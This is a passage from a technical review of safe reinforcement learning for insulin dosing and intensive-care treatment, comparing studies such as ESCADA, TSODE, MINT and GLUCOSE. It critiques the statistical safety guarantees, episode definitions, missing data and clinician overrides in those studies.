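Unlike most of the guarantees discussed earlier, this one covers every dose given during learning, but it applies to the modelled response without random noise. If that noise represents real variation between otherwise identical meals, and not just sensor error, a dose that meets the requirement can still cause hypoglycemia.

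Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA on all 30 virtual patients. The calculator that supplied the initial doses caused hypoglycemia after 6.1% of meals when used alone. ESCADA reduced this to 0.31% when it gave 15 doses for the same meal, and to 0.05% when it rotated through 30 different meals and could apply what it learned from one to the others. Some hypoglycemia remained partly because the calculator sometimes supplied unsafe initial doses. After the researchers tuned the calculator for each patient, the rate was 0.21% with the calculator alone and 0.07% with ESCADA.

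Without the rule that restricts it to safe doses, the algorithm had a rate of 1.75% with one repeated meal but 0.10% with rotating meals. Most of the improvement in the rotating test therefore came from learning across meals. The experiment measured glucose only once, 150 minutes after eating, so it would have missed a later low.

### Filtering doses by forecast

A controller can also forecast what a dose will do and reduce it if the forecast looks dangerous. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, call their version TSODE. Every three minutes, a learned policy proposes a dose of up to 3 units, and a neural network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes. The dose must satisfy

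$$\mathbb{P}\big(W \ge L,\; S \ge -\gamma\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $W$ is a weighted average of the predicted glucose levels, $S$ is their average rate of change, and $L$ and $\gamma$ are fixed thresholds. Conformal calibration sets the margin of error from past forecasting errors. If the dose fails, the controller searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, and gives none if it finds none.

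This is a chance constraint on one decision and the half hour that follows. A day has 480 decisions, so even at $\alpha = 1\%$ the union bound for the day exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. TSODE's forecast also ends before insulin has its strongest effect, which comes about 60 minutes after injection according to *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026). TSODE skips the forecast test when glucose is high and rising, which is when large doses are most likely, although fixed caps on insulin still apply.

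Even for a single decision, the filter's safety guarantee may hold with probability less than $1-\alpha$, because the filter selects doses using the same forecasts whose errors it is meant to control. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the forecast is too high by more than the allowed margin 50 times, which is consistent with $\alpha = 5\%$. If all 50 of those doses pass the filter but only 450 of the other 950 do, then 50 of the 500 doses the patient receives, or 10%, rely on a forecast with this error. Choosing the largest dose that passes makes such errors even more likely.

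Calibration can also become outdated when conditions change. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues calibrated forecast intervals to contain the true glucose level 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90.8% of the time under normal conditions and 87.2% when the simulated patients ate without telling the controller, even though the intervals were wider in the second case.

In TSODE's tests on virtual adults, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for a classical controller and 23.1% for one based on predictive control. A simple mealtime rule caused no hypoglycemia but kept glucose in range only 15% of the time. TSODE clearly improved on the classical and predictive controllers, but 8.8% is more than two hours a day, and the usual clinical goal is below 4%. The paper reports time in range inconsistently, as 87.9% in the abstract and an average of 83.75%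 in the results.

### Limits on doses and interventions

It is easier to guarantee limits on a controller's actions than on their effects. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues describe a controller, MINT, that combines fast-acting insulin with a slower kind that lowers glucose long after MINT gives it. MINT's state includes the insulin effects still to come and the remaining budget of interventions, which starts at 40 for a 24-hour episode. MINT cannot choose an action that uses more than the remaining budget, so no trajectory can exceed the initial budget.

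The budget limits how often the controller acts, and a separate shield rejects doses that it predicts will cause hypoglycemia. In tests on one virtual adolescent with one meal plan, MINT kept glucose in range 90.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the next best method. Glucose never fell below 70 with any method, but every method used the shield, and some gave so little insulin that glucose stayed between 255 and 375. The absence of hypoglycemia is therefore not evidence that the budget prevents it.

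The test also had only 25 episodes. None of MINT's ended early because of a severe glucose excursion, but even if the episodes had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the probability of such an ending would be 11% per episode.

Zhang and colleagues use a controller that adjusts insulin every five minutes. A final step limits each dose to 3 units and each change between doses to 0.75 units. They state that these limits do not guarantee a safe glucose level. In the run they analyzed, the final step altered every dose the controller proposed, by an average of 1.67 units, so the limits determined much of the treatment.

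The limit on changes can cause harm because it also applies to reductions. After a dose of 3 units, the controller must give at least 2.25, then 1.5, then 0.75 before it can stop. These three doses total 4.5 units, about a tenth of the average daily total in the experiment, and the controller must give them even if glucose is already falling.

The controller chooses among dose plans by simulating each one under 12 random disturbances and giving extra weight to the worst fifth of the results. This approach is related to conditional value at risk but sets no limit. The full method also penalizes uncertain forecasts. Compared with planning for the average alone, it reduced time below range from 6.1% to 3.8%, and from 18.4% to 11.0% for the most affected fifth of patients. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for this comparison, and elsewhere it reports the figure for the most affected fifth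 as 7.3%.

The next table shows time below range under normal conditions and four kinds of disturbance. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all low-glucose time that falls on the most affected fifth of patients, which is two of the ten virtual patients.

| Condition | All patients | Most affected fifth | Their share of all low-glucose time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.8% | 11.0% | 58% |
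| Random errors in doses | 10.3% | 24.0% | 47% |
| Noisy glucose sensor | 6.8% | 30.5% | 90% |
| Doses delayed by five minutes | 8.6% | 34.0% | 79% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 9.2% | 37.4% | 81% |

Under normal conditions, the average time below 70 mg/dL meets the clinical goal of less than 4%, but the most affected patients spend more than two and a half hours a day below that level. Adapting the dose limits to each patient's sensitivity to insulin reduces the average to 3.2%, and the final step then alters 72% of doses instead of 100%.

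### Carrying safety over to other patients

A policy that is safe for the patients it trained on may harm others who respond differently. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* with eight algorithms that limit an average cost. They covered type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump, in children, adolescents and adults. In each group, they trained every algorithm on one virtual patient and tested its policy on nine others.

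On unfamiliar patients, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. Constrained policy optimization, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only 37% of the time even for the patient it had trained on. Kwon and colleagues aimed for more than 80% time in range and a score below 5 on a standard index of glucose risk. All eight algorithms missed both targets on unfamiliar patients.

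Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and policies trained on many patients would probably transfer better. Still, the result shows that meeting a cost limit in training is weak evidence of safety for other patients. The cost in this study also includes penalties for intervening too often, so a policy can lower it without making glucose levels any safer.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that adapts its forecasts to each new patient's recent data. It discourages doses that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL within the forecast period, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the hypoglycemia threshold. They prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than that margin with probability at most $\alpha$, an allowed dose keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Like TSODE's guarantee, this one covers a single decision. The implemented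 shield also makes risky doses less likely but does not rule them out. It pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL because it would otherwise overreact to noise and repeatedly recommend carbohydrates.

The shield raised time in range by up to 14 points for type 2 patients with pumps, and by between 0 and 8 points for type 1 patients. It helped little when the underlying policy was poor, because it can only choose among doses that the policy proposes. Part of its advantage came from having data from the new patients, which the policies lacked.

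The number of virtual patients also limits what a simulator can establish about a population. Simulating one patient for a thousand days gives a precise estimate for that patient but no information about how the next one will respond. Suppose a policy never causes an event in any of Simglucose's 30 patients, however long the simulation runs. Even if those 30 were a random sample of real patients, the 95% upper bound on the population's average event probability would be $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%, unless the clinic made further assumptions about how patients differ. Without such assumptions, running the simulation longer with the same patients cannot certify a limit of 5% for a new one.

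### Sepsis and heart surgery

In intensive care, researchers mostly learn from hospital records. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They limit the expected total of several safety costs, such as those for low blood pressure or organ failure. They also want the policy to stay close to the treatments and patient conditions in the records, because their model of how patients respond is unreliable elsewhere. For this they write

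$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{every state and action up to step } H \text{ is within the data}\big) > 1 - \beta.$$

This limits the probability, per episode, that the trajectory leaves the range of past cases, while harm to the patient is limited only on average. A patient can bleed or die without the trajectory leaving that range, since the records include patients who did. In practice, the algorithm replaces the probability with an average discounted cost, as in the conservative approximation described earlier.

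The theorem about staying within the data also appears to contain an error. Its printed formula squares the number of samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, squares the gap between two of the theorem's settings. With a gap of one percentage point, the printed formula requires only 13 samples to be 95% sure that the estimated region lies within the true one, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000.

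Yan and colleagues estimate that their policy would reduce mortality by 78% compared with doctors' decisions, which would be an extraordinary gain from changing doses alone. Because the estimate comes from past records, it can be distorted by hidden factors and model error, and it should be checked before the policy is trusted.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a program trained to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. GLUCOSE learns the distribution of possible returns for each dose but does not explicitly limit the probability of hypoglycemia. The study reports that, under doctors' care, at least 7.6% of the 6,148 patients in the development records had hypoglycemia (a reading below 70 mg/dL), as did 7.2% of 649 patients in records from other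 hospitals. If an episode is one day, ordinary care would not have met a 5% limit on the probability of hypoglycemia per episode.

No comparable figure exists for the program, because it has not set any patient's doses. Desman and colleagues instead estimated its return with fitted Q-evaluation. On the internal test patients, the program scored 0.0 and doctors scored −1.29, but the program's score is probably too favorable because the team trained 200 models and chose the one that did best on those same patients. The external records give a fairer comparison, with −0.63 for the program and −1.02 for doctors.

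They also asked two intensive-care doctors to review recommendations for 20 patients without knowing which came from the program. The doctors rated the program at least as safe as the humans it was compared with. These ratings are useful evidence that the doses look reasonable to experts, but they don't measure how often adverse events occur, and 20 patients would be too few to measure that.

### What each study limits

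The table lists the harm each study considers, the quantity it limits and the result it measured.

| Study | Harm considered | Quantity limited | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian Toolkit | Low glucose, weighted by severity | Average daily penalty, relative to the doctor's settings | Simulator, one adult | Penalty of 5.4 under the doctor's settings |
| Demirel and colleagues | Glucose outside 70–180 after a meal | Modelled response to every dose | Simulator, 30 patients | Hypoglycemia after 0.05–0.31% of meals |
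| Liu and colleagues (TSODE) | Low or fast-falling glucose | Probability per decision, over 30 minutes | Simulator, adults | Below 70 for 8.8% of the time |
| Mguni and colleagues | Glucose below 70, handled by a shield | Number of interventions in every trajectory | Simulator, one adolescent | No time below 70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Glucose below 70 | Size of each dose and each change | Simulator, ten patients | Below 70 for 3.8% of the time |
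| Kwon and colleagues | Glucose outside 70–180 | Average cost | Simulator, nine new patients per group | Outside the range 22–26% of the time for seven algorithms |
| Yan and colleagues | Dangerous conditions, and leaving the data | Average costs | Records of sepsis patients | Estimated mortality 78% lower than under doctors |
| Desman and colleagues | Glucose below 70 | No explicit limit | Records after heart surgery | 7.2–7.6% of patients, under doctors' doses |

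None of these studies establishes a limit on the probability of an adverse event during a patient's day or course of treatment. ESCADA comes closest if each meal is treated as an episode, because its rates are then event probabilities per episode and its theorem covers every meal in the learning period. But the rates depend on one glucose reading in a simulator, and the theorem depends on assumptions about how glucose responds to insulin.

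The Seldonian method could support a limit per episode without changing its structure. With an indicator cost and fresh episodes from the candidate policy, its safety test becomes the binomial test described earlier. The diabetes tutorial uses a different constraint because a doctor may care more about not making hypoglycemia worse than about meeting a fixed tolerance that the current treatment already exceeds.

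### Choosing the episode and the event

A 5% limit means little until the clinic chooses the length of an episode. If days are independent, a 5% risk of hypoglycemia per day becomes 30% per week. Kwon and colleagues trained on episodes of one day and tested on episodes of seven, so an unchanged limit per episode would have been about seven times as strict in testing. With three meals a day, ESCADA's rate of 0.05% per meal adds up to a 42% chance of at least one event in a year.

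A patient who takes insulin for life may prefer a limit on the risk per year. An annual risk of at most 5% requires a daily risk of at most 0.014%. Shorter episodes do not make the limit easier to certify. At 95% confidence, the clinic needs 59 event-free years if it counts years, or about 21,300 event-free days (58 years) if it counts days.

Where one episode ends and the next begins also affects which adverse events are counted. Insulin injected at 11 p.m. can cause hypoglycemia after midnight. If each day is a separate episode that starts from a fresh state, as in the Seldonian tutorial's simulations, that event is not counted in any episode, and a policy trained this way could learn to give too much insulin in the evening. The clinic can avoid this by carrying the remaining insulin into the next day's state, or by monitoring for events until the last dose has worn off.

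Hospital care divides more naturally into episodes, such as a stay in intensive care, but these vary in length. A policy that keeps patients there longer exposes them to more decisions and more chances of an adverse event.

The threshold that defines an event can change the result just as much. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, glucose was below 70 for 3.8% of the time but below 54, a common threshold for more serious hypoglycemia, for 1.2%. A clinic that counts every reading below 70 may make its policy too cautious, because a brief dip to 68 does little harm and high glucose also has risks. Counting only readings below 54 would leave milder hypoglycemia unrestricted. Separate limits for the two thresholds, like those for any bleed and a fatal one, would restrict both.

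Requiring glucose to stay below the threshold for 15 minutes would exclude isolated sensor errors, but whether an event has occurred would then depend on the past few readings. The state must therefore include how long glucose has been low, for the same reason that it must include a record of past events.

### Events that nobody records

Insulin pumps with continuous sensors measure glucose every few minutes, while hospital records often contain at most one value per hour. Desman and colleagues arranged their data in hourly steps and filled gaps with the last known value. A period of low glucose that began and ended between two measurements would be missing from the data, so the true share of patients with hypoglycemia may be above 7.6%. Nurses also measure glucose more often when they are worried about a patient, which makes recorded rates hard to compare between groups.

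Excluding patients can also hide adverse events. The same study left out patients who died within 24 hours of entering intensive care, some of whom may have had hypoglycemia. It also excluded 4,838 patients from the external records because their drug doses were not clearly documented. These choices are reasonable for training a dosing program, but a limit on event probability applies to everyone the program will treat, including patients with poor records.

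Missing readings also cause events directly. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, losing 5% of sensor readings at random more than doubled the average time below range. A safety test that discards days with missing data would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous days. The clinic could count a day with a long gap as an adverse event unless other evidence shows that the patient was well. This makes the estimate conservative and gives the clinic a reason to fix its sensors.

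### Doctors who override advice

In a hospital, a dosing program normally advises a doctor, who decides the dose. In the heart-surgery study, doctors' recorded doses matched the program's recommendations 27.3% of the time in the internal test and 20.3% in the external records. Those doctors never saw the recommendations, so the figures show how much practice would have to change for patients to receive the program's policy, not how often doctors would have rejected its advice.

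If the hourly matches were independent, practically no patient's doses would have matched the program's for a full 24 hours. They are not independent, since a stable patient may need the same dose for many hours, but full days of matching are probably still rare and concentrated among easy cases. Desman and colleagues found that patients spent more time in range when their doses were close to the recommendations. This could happen even if following the recommendations had no benefit, because stable patients are easier to treat and clinicians are more likely to agree with the program about their doses.

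Doctors and the program differed most at glucose levels near 140, where doctors in the internal test gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin while the program recommended 1.8. If doctors using the program kept overriding it in those cases, patients would still receive the extra insulin, and the program's lower doses would prevent few adverse events.

Overrides do not always add safety. Demirel and colleagues asked a clinical dietitian to choose doses for five virtual adults after seeing 20 examples from each. Her doses controlled glucose slightly less well than the standard calculator's, and ESCADA's doses controlled it better than both. Because she could not examine or question the patients, the test is weak evidence about doctors at the bedside, but it illustrates how hard it is to infer a person's response to insulin from a short record.

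A clinic should therefore test the whole procedure, including the program, the doctor's right to override it and any rules for doing so. The result holds only while doctors behave as they did during the test, and they may trust the program more after months without an event. Similarly, in Kwon and colleagues' simulator, a model of patient behaviour determines which recommendations the patient accepts, so their results depend on that model as well as on the dosing policy.

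### Prospective trials

None of the studies in the table enrolled patients to test a chance constraint, but prospective research on reinforcement learning for insulin has begun. In 2024, Jafar and colleagues published a proof-of-concept trial of personalized doses for high-fat meals and aerobic exercise in type 1 diabetes. Desman and colleagues propose testing GLUCOSE in a silent trial, then a clinical one.

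Their records can be used to estimate how large a trial of a per-episode limit would have to be. Suppose the program, used with doctors' oversight, reduced the share of patients with hypoglycemia on the first day from about 7.5% to 3%. The trial would then need about 830 patients on the program to have a 90% chance of certifying a 5% limit at 95% confidence. If the program reduced the share only to 4%, the trial would need about 3,700.
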